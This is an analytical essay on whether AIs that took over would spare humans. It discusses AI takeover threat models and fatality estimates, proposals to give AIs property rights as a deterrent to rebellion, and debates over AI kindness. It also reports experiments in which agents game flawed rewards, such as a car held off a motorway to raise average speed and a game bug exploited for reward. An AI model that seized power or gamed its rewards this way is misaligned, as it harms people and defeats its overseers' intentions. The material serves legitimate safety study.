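### Would AIs need property rights among themselves?

People might keep their property even if AIs no longer needed their work. If many AIs with different goals trade under one system of law, they benefit from secure property. Taking everything from people would show that the law doesn't protect anyone who has become weak, and an AI that expects newer models to overtake it has reason to worry about that precedent. One reason human societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty is that younger people expect to be old themselves.

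Suppose people own 1% of everything and the AIs own 99%. Taking the last 1% would raise the AIs' share from 99% to 100%. If taking it also raises their chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point, they are worse off on average. So the less people own, the smaller the risk needed to deter the AIs from taking it.

The weakness in this argument is that the AIs may be able to rob people without endangering one another. If they can agree to rob only humans, and trust each other to stop there, the added risk could be close to zero, so even 1% would be worth taking. European settlers enforced property law among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. The argument is more convincing for a gradual change in which AIs have rival interests and no coalition can safely seize everything. Even then, it implies only that people would keep what they own, which may not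 be enough to live on.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want to change the law before AIs become that powerful. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. An AI whose goals differ from the company's therefore has little to lose by rebelling, and threats of further punishment do not deter it. They model the conflict as another prisoner's dilemma, in which an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down. Mutual peace gives each side a payoff of 3,000, mutual attack gives each 1,000, and a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 while the opponent gets 0.

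One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to attack would be useless, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce an ordinary sale, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In the proposal's model, each sale gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 sales each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

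They contrast this with merely giving AIs a right not to be deleted. People would lose whatever such a right gave the AIs, so the AIs would expect people to withdraw it when keeping it meant losing a lot. Trade benefits both sides, which gives people a continuing reason to respect the contracts.

The figure of 1,667 sales leaves out any preference for earlier payoffs. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including one would generally just increase the number of sales needed, but that is true only for patient traders. If each sale is worth δ times the one before it, endless sales are worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, an AI would have to value a payoff a year from now at more than about 80% of the same payoff today. More frequent or more valuable sales would lower this threshold, but an impatient AI might never earn enough from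 trade to prefer it.

A patient AI might still attack if it expected people to attack, since it would get 1,000 by fighting back and 0 by trading. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace and war are both equilibria in their model. They hope that legal rights would give each side reason to expect peace from the other.

Another worry is that AIs could spend their earnings on becoming powerful enough to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI able to win would still have reason to attack only if victory were worth more than continued trade. They would make AIs' rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people, and would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves freely. But they design the scheme for AIs of roughly human ability, within wide limits. They say that an arbitrarily powerful AI could attack with trivial losses, and would have neither of the incentives to cooperate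 in their model.

### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

Hume similarly argued in *Of Justice* that people's rules of justice exist only because they are useful. He thought nobody would have invented property if nature supplied everyone with more than they could want.

Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us in how we treated them. They would own things only as long as we allowed it, and our compassion would be their only protection.

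*Hume on Resentment* reads the passage as limiting true society to rough equals, whose interests help shape the conventions that create duties of justice. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, describes the paragraph as controversial. We can reject Hume's view as an account of justice and say that robbing people is unjust even when they cannot hit back. But as a prediction about a self-interested optimiser, it matches the bottom row of the bargaining table.

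In Hume's case, mercy remains without fairness because he assumes the stronger party is human and has some compassion. A machine in the same position might have no compassion. Hume didn't think compassion was reliable even among people. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans tempted them to imagine themselves in the stronger party's position and to throw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

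He was more optimistic about women. He wrote that men together were strong enough to deny women all property, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance, largely through their charms. That explanation is dated, but a group too weak to defeat the strong when they are united may still do well if some of the strong have a reason to take its side. The same could be true of people living among rival AIs.

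### Gauthier's case for keeping agreements

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested agents have reason to become fair, not just to act fairly when someone might punish them. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever that pays. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with those it expects to keep them too. If others can judge an agent's disposition well enough, the constrained maximiser benefits from agreements that nobody would offer a straightforward maximiser.

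We can test this with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose half of all traders are constrained, and two constrained traders recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time. A straightforward trader fools a constrained one 20% of the time, and in all other meetings both sides get 1. Constrained traders then average 1.7 and straightforward traders average 1.4. If deception works 40% of the time, constrained traders average 1.6 and straightforward traders average 1.8. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on how easily others can detect a false promise, and a stronger optimiser may be better at hiding one.

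Gauthier also bars each side from bringing to the bargain any advantage it gained by making the other side worse off, so a planner that could get 90 units by force could not use that 90 as its starting point. He argues that people have no reason to comply willingly with a bargain based on coercion. This gives the planner a reason to accept the limit only if it needs the villagers' willing compliance. If it can take all 100 units without their compliance, no agreement can improve its position, and Gauthier's argument gives it no reason to constrain itself. He accepted a similar consequence of his theory, that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside the morality that agreement supports.

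An earlier agreement might still protect the villagers. Suppose the planner promised to take only 40 units back when the villagers could resist, and has since become strong enough to take everything. A constrained maximiser would keep the promise, because it is disposed to keep agreements it had reason to make. A straightforward maximiser would have made the same promise but kept it only while the villagers could fight. To benefit from Gauthier's argument, the villagers would have to tell the two apart while they could still refuse the deal.

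## Human kindness as evidence about artificial minds

In game theory, a stronger party has no reason to leave anything for a village that can't resist, yet people often leave something for others who can't punish them. Humans are the only known case of highly intelligent minds that show some mercy, so their conduct is worth considering alongside the arguments and theorems. AI researchers disagree sharply about how much it tells us about AI, partly because it is a single case and partly because nobody builds an AI the way a human grows up.

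### How people divide money

Economists have run the ultimatum game with real money for decades. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and the other players refused 16% of offers. They refused less often when the offered share was larger or there was more money to divide.

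An average offer of 40% could come from a sense of fairness or from fear of a refusal. The dictator game separates the two, because one player divides the money and the other has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator Games*, pooled more than 600 versions of the experiment and found that dictators gave away about 28% on average. Some 36% gave nothing and 17% gave half. The two averages come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people still give well over half as much when the other player cannot retaliate.

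A small change to the game can reduce that generosity. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer of them gave anything, and many took. Players' choices seem to depend partly on what they think a decent person would do in the experiment, and the option to take money changes their idea of that. A powerful AI, like these dictators, could take as well as give.

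Most of these players were students in rich countries. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers above half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts a person in the giver's debt. How much a society's people traded in markets and how much their livelihood depended on cooperating outside the family together accounted for about two thirds of the variation in average offers.

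No society behaved like a group of payoff maximisers. But average offers differed by more than a factor of two between societies, even though the people in them had the same kind of brain, so upbringing and custom evidently matter a lot. This is mildly encouraging for the prospect of training an AI to be generous, but it also suggests that generosity doesn't simply come with intelligence.

### Where human kindness may have come from

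Biologists explain some kindness by shared genes. Under a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping relatives can spread if rb > c, where c is the loss to the helper, b is the gain to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an r of one half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread when the gain is more than twice the loss.

Helping an unrelated person can benefit the helper if that person is likely to return the favour, or if onlookers become more willing to deal with the helper. Neither explains why people are kind to anonymous strangers in a laboratory, let alone to cows. The usual explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where most people they met were relatives, people who could return a favour, or witnesses. A general inclination to be kind worked well enough there, and people kept it after they moved to cities.

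Empathy may have shaped the human inclination to kindness. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks it plausible that people predict one another with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause something like pain in the person imagining it. An AI might predict people with machinery that has no connection to whatever plays the role of pain in the AI. It could then predict our suffering accurately without being disturbed by it.

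Soares also points out that our ancestors needed allies who would trust them, and kindness was only one possible way to earn that trust. They might instead have earned it through a record of honesty, or by having minds that others could easily read. Even creatures that came to care about each other could differ in many details, such as how long their patience lasts and which kinds of cheating they notice. He expects an AI that differs from us in those details to end up with something we wouldn't recognise as niceness.

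### What it would cost to spare Earth

Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight, in the posts that MIRI republished, is about how much an optimiser would give up by showing mercy. His figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is the share of the Sun's light that Earth blocks. Earth blocks a disc of radius r = 6.4 million metres, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of radius d = 150 billion metres. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of the sphere gives r²/(4d²), or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches his figure.

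Keeping people alive could take much less power than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion use about 800 gigawatts. The table compares these two needs with three small shares of the Sun's output.

| Share of the Sun's output | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives | Compared with 800 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 2,200 times as much | 480 million times as much |
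| A billionth | 2.2 times as much | 480,000 times as much |
| A trillionth | 1/450 as much | 480 times as much |

Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, so we actually need far more than 800 gigawatts. An AI that gave us a billionth of the Sun's output could still let sunlight reach Earth as it does now, but one that gave us only a trillionth would have to move us into some sort of shelter.

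Yudkowsky uses the example of Arnault's $77 to argue that a tiny price is no reason to pay, which he calls a narrow claim. Even a billionaire who spent $77 each on random things would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. So we need to know whether the AI would have some wish to spare people, and the human evidence might help with that.

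### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano agrees that AIs won't share our values automatically, but he disputes that they will almost certainly care so little about us that they would rather use our atoms for something else. By kindness he means giving some weight to what existing weak agents want. He is interested only in very small amounts of it, enough to motivate a trivial effort but not a sacrifice.

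Christiano thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which makes a millionth about $100 million. He argues that we kill cows because it gets us something we want, and that we wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. People kill tens of billions of farm animals every year, so we are plainly less kind when kindness requires a larger sacrifice. This is consistent with Christiano's claim, which is about cases where kindness requires almost no sacrifice.

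He thinks an AI could resemble us in this because he doubts that any process selects strongly against tiny amounts of kindness, which use almost no resources. Whether a mind has them then depends on accidents of how it forms its preferences. If those preferences are a messy collection with many parts, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. AIs may also turn out this way because developers train them to imitate people, who are known to be kind, and because people reward them for behaving kindly or at least for seeming to.

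One objection to using human kindness as evidence is that humans may have singled it out because they happen to have it. Every species might think its own quirks are common. Christiano replies that this would be a fair complaint if we had noticed that humans like art and predicted that AIs would too. But any species that builds a powerful AI will ask whether the AI will spare it, whatever that species is like, so we didn't choose the question because of the answer we happened to get from ourselves.

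Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to many contingencies. Humans needed to trade favours and weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of them, they tended to be allied with whoever lived nearby, and some adopted religions that told them to be good. As Christiano understands him, Yudkowsky concludes that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and that machine learning has almost no chance of producing niceness. Christiano thinks a long list of causes makes kindness in other minds more likely. If each of ten factors had an independent 50% chance of appearing in another kind of mind, and any one of them were enough for slight kindness, only one mind in 1,024 would have no kindness.

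This reasoning is weakest in assuming that the factors are independent. Most of the ten factors on Yudkowsky's list belong to animals that lived in small groups and depended on one another, so a mind with a different history might lack all ten. Christiano answers that AIs have factors of their own, including their training on human writing. That seems right, though nobody knows how much any of these factors contributes.

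Christiano grants one argument that AIs might end up less kind than people. Evolution shaped people's motives while they were fairly stupid and had little time to revise them once people were clever enough to see when kindness was a waste, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets cleverer. He thinks this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in the training tasks, but he agrees that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious disadvantage will eventually stop being kind. An AI trained to win contracts from rivals, or to fight a war, might meet many such cases.

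Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thinks we should strongly avoid one even if everyone survived. He expects the deaths to come mainly from causes other than indifference. AIs fighting one another might be unable to risk even a few days' delay to spare us, and a fairly weak AI might find killing people the easiest way to win. An AI could also have some preference about Earth that conflicted with our survival.

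### Is it the right kind of kindness?

Soares calls Christiano's notion of kindness "pseudokindness", because he thinks the ordinary word carries too many associations. He accepts that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, but he doubts that an AI would satisfy them in that way.

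If an AI granted every human wish that fit within its trillionth, only the most careful people might manage to wish for things that left them alive and well. A baby has preferences too, and it is unclear whether satisfying them means letting the baby grow up. An AI could go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares thinks that we should hope for the last of these, and that it is only a small part of the wide range of things an AI could count as respecting preferences.

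He doubts that humans are pseudokind themselves. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, he would rather spend it on that. He guesses that people who met a young alien civilisation would also teach it friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. If human kindness does come mixed with a desire to improve whoever receives it, then humans, the one known case, don't provide the evidence Christiano needs.

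A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* offers a harder version of this test. In it, a planet of conscious beings believes, as a matter of conventional morality, that the best future is one in which they all die, children included, and become paperclips. They would strongly object to anyone who tried to stop them. The commenter predicts that many humans would demand that we intervene by force.

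Christiano thinks most of this is misleading about how narrow the target is. When ordinary people try to help a creature and see that it hates the help, they try something else. They don't need a complete theory of what the creature would want after long reflection to notice that it doesn't want to be murdered. He asks us to imagine the weaker species discussing us before we arrive. One of them says that humans gain nothing from killing them and seem to care slightly, so perhaps humans will leave them alone. Another is sure that humans will remake their society in a way as bad as death. Christiano finds the first speaker more sensible.

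Soares replied that help people hate is less of a danger than a series of steps they accept one at a time, which leads somewhere they would never have chosen at the start. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with arbitrary drives might keep people and warp them instead of killing them, and he said the argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this. He also said he wasn't sure he would put more than 90% on his own view that people would end up dead.

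Christiano has the stronger argument about whether an AI would kill us, because an AI that cares at all about what we want, in almost any sense, will quickly learn that we want to live. Soares is more convincing about what our lives would be like after that, since we could survive under someone else's idea of what is good for us and still find it quite horrible.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, raised a different doubt in the same discussion. He expects the concept of kindness to break down as a mind thinks harder about it. A reflective mind might decide it has no reason to favour the beings who happen to exist over better ones it could create. He suspects he would reach this view himself. Christiano doesn't believe most people would, and he notes that this is now a prediction about human nature, on which AI risk experts have no special authority.

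### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its online supplement answers the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* with "Not in the way that matters."

Yudkowsky and Soares object to treating alignment as a single scale. If an AI acts nicely 95% of the time, they argue, it doesn't follow that the AI is 95% nice or that it would create a future that is 95% nice. They imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it gives us the same best day over and over. They don't think anyone will build this AI, but they use it to illustrate how a mind could share nearly all our desires and still produce a future we would hate once it could get exactly what it wanted.

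They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that one of an AI's millions of preferences is for "free people getting what they want", and that it devotes a billionth of the universe to this. Their best guess is that the result would still disappoint us, because the AI's other preferences would distort it. Human conservationists want to preserve nature, but many of them would eliminate parasites that eat animals alive if they had the power. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change us. It might also count every living thing as a person, and so could build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

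In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares regard human extinction as overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but not as certain. They think it should be possible in principle to build an AI that is motivated to do what people mean, without anyone listing every human value, but that today's training methods are far too crude for it. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

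Transformer's *Book Review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often compare humans with animals but have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. Soares had answered a similar question about horses and cows in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Some horses survived the arrival of the car because some people like them. Cows are still useful to us, and he expects their numbers to fall too if laboratories learn to grow good meat. His answer about horses explains the monkeys well enough, but it relies on Christiano's point that human fondness protects animals we don't need. The disagreement is about whether an AI would have any such fondness for us.

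The book relies heavily on evolution here. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar, and we ended up wanting ice cream, which didn't exist when the taste evolved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs preferences that are just as far from what the trainers intended. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this step "barely justified". Christiano had already noticed a tension in it. Weaker pressures on our ancestors produced kindness that still extends to strangers and animals in a world quite unlike theirs, so it is odd to expect selection for kind behaviour in an AI to produce some strange substitute for kindness.

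In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that alien motives would be a real problem in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes and optimised for them extremely hard, and says that human-like motives with minor flaws might be a problem there too. But he argues that developers don't need to build such an AI, and he worries less about strange motives in systems of intermediate ability. His argument makes the evidence from human kindness less important, because an AI that isn't trying to remake the world could leave us alone without loving us. Yudkowsky would answer that developers will go on to build the strongly optimising kind, because it earns more.

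William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, was disappointed by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extreme, between 1% and 40%, and asks how anyone can be confident that all the safety work now possible will be insufficient. His objection is mostly about whether a takeover will happen, so someone could accept his figures and still think that an AI that did take over would spare nobody.

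Other researchers treat human kindness as a design to copy. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from the premise that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too. But according to the essay, nobody yet knows what code would give an AI good social motives. If researchers solved that problem, the AI's kindness would no longer depend on luck.

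### How much of the hope rests on kindness?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He expects the greatest danger to come from very fast industrial growth, which could boil the oceans as a side effect. Sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

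Greenblatt thought it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. His estimate counted both kindness and the possibility that other powerful beings, such as aliens the AIs expect to meet, might offer them something in return for preserving us. It also included acausal trade, a kind of bargain between parties that can't communicate but can predict each other's actions.

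In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimated the two separately. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping us alive. He gave about a 75% chance that outside trade would provide the same incentive, if the AIs took such trades seriously and nobody offered them more for something else. If the two were independent and his conditions held, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original figure. So most of Greenblatt's optimism comes from hypothetical trading partners. Someone who thinks those trades fanciful would be left with roughly a one in three chance, based largely on the human example.

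Levin responded to Greenblatt's estimate in 2026, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, and praised Greenblatt's work in general. Another estimate, made in response to Greenblatt's, puts expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%. It gives more weight to AIs that don't calmly weigh their losses in galaxies. For example, an AI might kill people deliberately, even at great loss to itself, after a discovery in physics upsets its picture of the world.

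### The fact in dispute

Both sides accept that an AI with no concern for people, and no outside reason to spare them, would probably kill them. They also agree that sparing people would take few of the AI's resources. They disagree about whether an AI trained before anyone has worked out how to make it care about people would still tend to want existing people to get what they want, in a way that holds up once the AI is powerful.

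The form of an AI's concern for people matters as much as whether it has any. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay says that he values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and that he buys only peaches rather than giving 1% of his pantry to apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with people to the same world without them, and still prefer one more galaxy to either, much as the water planner with a small weight on the village may send it nothing. Another commenter estimates that the matter needed to support one person for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. An AI that thinks in such terms would have to give up a great deal of computing to support people.

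Greenblatt replies that caring slightly, as he uses the phrase, means being willing to give up a small fraction of whatever one has. People often seem to care in this way. Even fairly committed utilitarians, who judge acts by their total benefit, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answer that this is a human habit, and that an AI trained to get results has no obvious reason to share it.

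Suppose we knew nothing about how often intelligent minds are slightly kind, and then observed one that was. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, that the next mind is also slightly kind. That assumes the next mind comes from the same source as the first. If there is only an even chance that whatever made humans kind also operates in AI training, and no chance of kindness otherwise, the figure falls to one third. To put the chance of kindness below 1%, we would have to be more than 98% sure that whatever made humans kind does not operate in AI training.

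That much certainty seems hard to justify, given how little anyone knows about why humans are kind. Soares also argues for a low figure by denying that humans count as a success. If our kindness would lead us to remake the creatures we meant to help, then nobody has yet observed a mind of the kind we need. The human evidence can't settle whether we would do this, because people have never had as much power over another intelligent species as a superintelligence would have over us.

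## Experiments that make the optimiser stronger

The inspector who found water in the village could learn more by strengthening the planner's search while keeping its objective the same. Researchers have tried something like this with real systems. In some experiments, they wrote the objective themselves, trained agents of increasing ability on it, and measured the effects on things it left out. In others, they had language models play economic games and allowed them more reasoning. The games show how a model treats another player, but it is much harder to tell what the model is trying to achieve.

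### Picking the best of many answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the planner's random splits. A language model wrote n answers to the same request, a reward model scored them, and the experimenters kept the highest-scoring answer. A reward model is a network that has learned to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the experimenters used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its "gold" scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them.

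As n grew, the imitation's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To measure how far the selection had moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score, which they set to 0 at the start, followed this curve:

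R = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the imitation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 answers, the gold score would have lost about 44% of its gain by 60,000 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about five million answers, if the formula still held that far out. In this setting, moderate search raises the gold score, and further search lowers it slowly.

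More search eventually lowered the quality of the answers, but using a larger, more capable language model to write them did not make this happen sooner. Gao and colleagues compared a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, with one of 6 billion. The larger model gained less from the selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same d, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same for both models.

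*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a law of the same kind fits newer training methods that use no separate reward model, so the pattern doesn't depend on one way of training. It used GPT-4's judgements as a substitute for the true quality of the answers. These experiments test what happens to a proxy, but they provide little evidence about how an optimiser treats others, because nobody loses anything when an answer gets worse.

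### A car that never joins the motorway

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) describe an experiment that is closer to the villagers' situation. They trained agents in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and the arcade game Riverraid, using nine flawed rewards in all. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

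In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged and leave it there. The cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those joining it, so average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck. Every network had the same reward, and the small ones apparently merged because they hadn't found the plan that scored higher.

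Once the network passed a certain size, the flawed reward jumped and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and they found a phase transition in four. Three of those four came from the traffic simulations, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common sudden changes are.

In the other four cases, larger networks did no such harm. In Riverraid, for example, an agent flew a plane and earned reward for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high flawed reward without flying.

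### Language models that reason before they play

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether those steps make a model more or less cooperative, with 100 trials in each condition.

The main test was a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared project. The experimenters double the contributions and divide the total equally, so each contribution gives 50 points to every player, including the contributor. Everyone ends with 200 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does, but each player earns more by keeping the points, whatever the others do.

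OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado made it write out a chain of reasoning first, the rate had dropped steeply once the chain reached five or six steps, and it did not recover with longer chains. With 15 steps it was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%.

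They then compared four ordinary models with reasoning counterparts from the same companies. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which the model was the dictator and had 100 points to divide.

| Model | Share given away as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Contributed to public good (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16 | 20 |
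| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 | 99 |
| The same, with extended thinking | 32% | 96 | 93 |

The OpenAI and Google models fit the paper's title very well, but the Anthropic and DeepSeek models don't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated almost every time when it reasoned, so testing only Anthropic's model would have suggested that reasoning barely matters. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, so reasoning could hardly reduce its cooperation further.

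The dictator game produced the most consistent result. It is also the closest of the three games to a test of mercy, because the partner can't force the model to share. Reasoning reduced giving in all four model families, by 15% to 43%, but the least generous model still gave away 28 points out of 100, about as much as people give on average.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and sharing in what GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less as the rounds went on.

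Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a longer game with a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by 60% before the members divide it equally. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and fine one another and a group whose members can't. Agents spend their own tokens to reward or fine others, so enforcing cooperation is also a contribution to the group.

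The four ordinary models never free-rode, which the paper defines as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, averaging 18.7 tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 and free-rode 69% of the time, while o1-preview free-rode 51% of the time in its single run. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, never free-rode at its medium setting and did so only 7% of the time at its low one. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 14.3 tokens here but had contributed in only 23 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials, so the rules of the game evidently matter a great deal, even when a model's reasoning stays the same.

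### What were the models trying to do?

We can learn what stronger search does only if the objective stays fixed, and neither group of experimenters gave the models a fixed objective. Li and Shirado's prompts describe the payoffs and add that "preferable strategies" are uncertain. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* ask for the best strategy without saying for whom. A model therefore has to infer what the experimenters want, and a longer chain of reasoning gives it more chances to settle on an answer.

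For example, one of GPT-4o's reasoning chains had five steps: clarify the objective, analyse cooperation, analyse defection, compare the outcomes, and "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt had not mentioned self-interest. In that trial, GPT-4o added the goal during its reasoning, rather than using reasoning to pursue a fixed goal more effectively.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by telling every model to maximise its own points. They tested six models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In single-round games, the newer models nearly always defected. These included Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning on or off, and Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model.

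Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and even it free-rode in roughly 80% of the public goods games. That is a large drop from a contribution rate of 96%, but we can't attribute all of it to the stated goal. Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason step by step, and that alone lowered its cooperation in Li and Shirado's experiment.

These results only weakly support the claim that strength alone gives a system no reason to share, because a model that follows instructions will defect when the experimenters tell it to care only about its own points.

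When the prompt leaves the goal open, defection doesn't necessarily mean selfishness either. Many textbooks say that a rational player defects in the prisoner's dilemma, and a model may be repeating that answer. The dictator game results support this reading for o1. A player who wanted only points would give nothing, but o1 gave away 42% on average and gave nothing in only 16% of trials. Simple greed doesn't explain both this generosity and o1's refusal to cooperate in 84 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, where its gift would have been worth twice as much to the partner.

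The models' written reasons in *Corrupted by Reasoning* support the same conclusion. When choosing a group, the models that became more cooperative and the one that became less so both mentioned maximising their payoff about 94% of the time. They differed more over whether cooperation would achieve it. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, argued that contributing all its tokens would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own. But in a group of seven, each token it contributed directly returned only about 0.23 to it, so its argument was wrong unless the others rewarded it or followed its example. If it was wrong, Llama's generosity resembles that of the planner that draws one random split, and a better search could end it.

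Wording matters too. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project but kept the rules and payoffs the same, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. This result comes from a single run.

### Newer models and repeated games

The discouraging results from single rounds don't carry over to longer games. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

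Tewolde and colleagues tested what makes models cooperate when they are instructed to be selfish. They scored the results on a scale where 0% is what the players earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. In single rounds, the models averaged 7%. The average rose to 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 70% when they could hand their decisions to a mediator, and 80% when they could make contracts with payments. Reputation was much less effective, with an average of only 23% to 32% when partners changed every round and players could look up one another's past conduct.

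The more capable models used these arrangements better. With a mediator, GPT-4o reached 24%, while the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 models reached between 76% and 87%. The most common reasons they gave for cooperating were their own payoff and strategic play. Game theory leads us to expect this conditional fairness from a self-interested optimiser.

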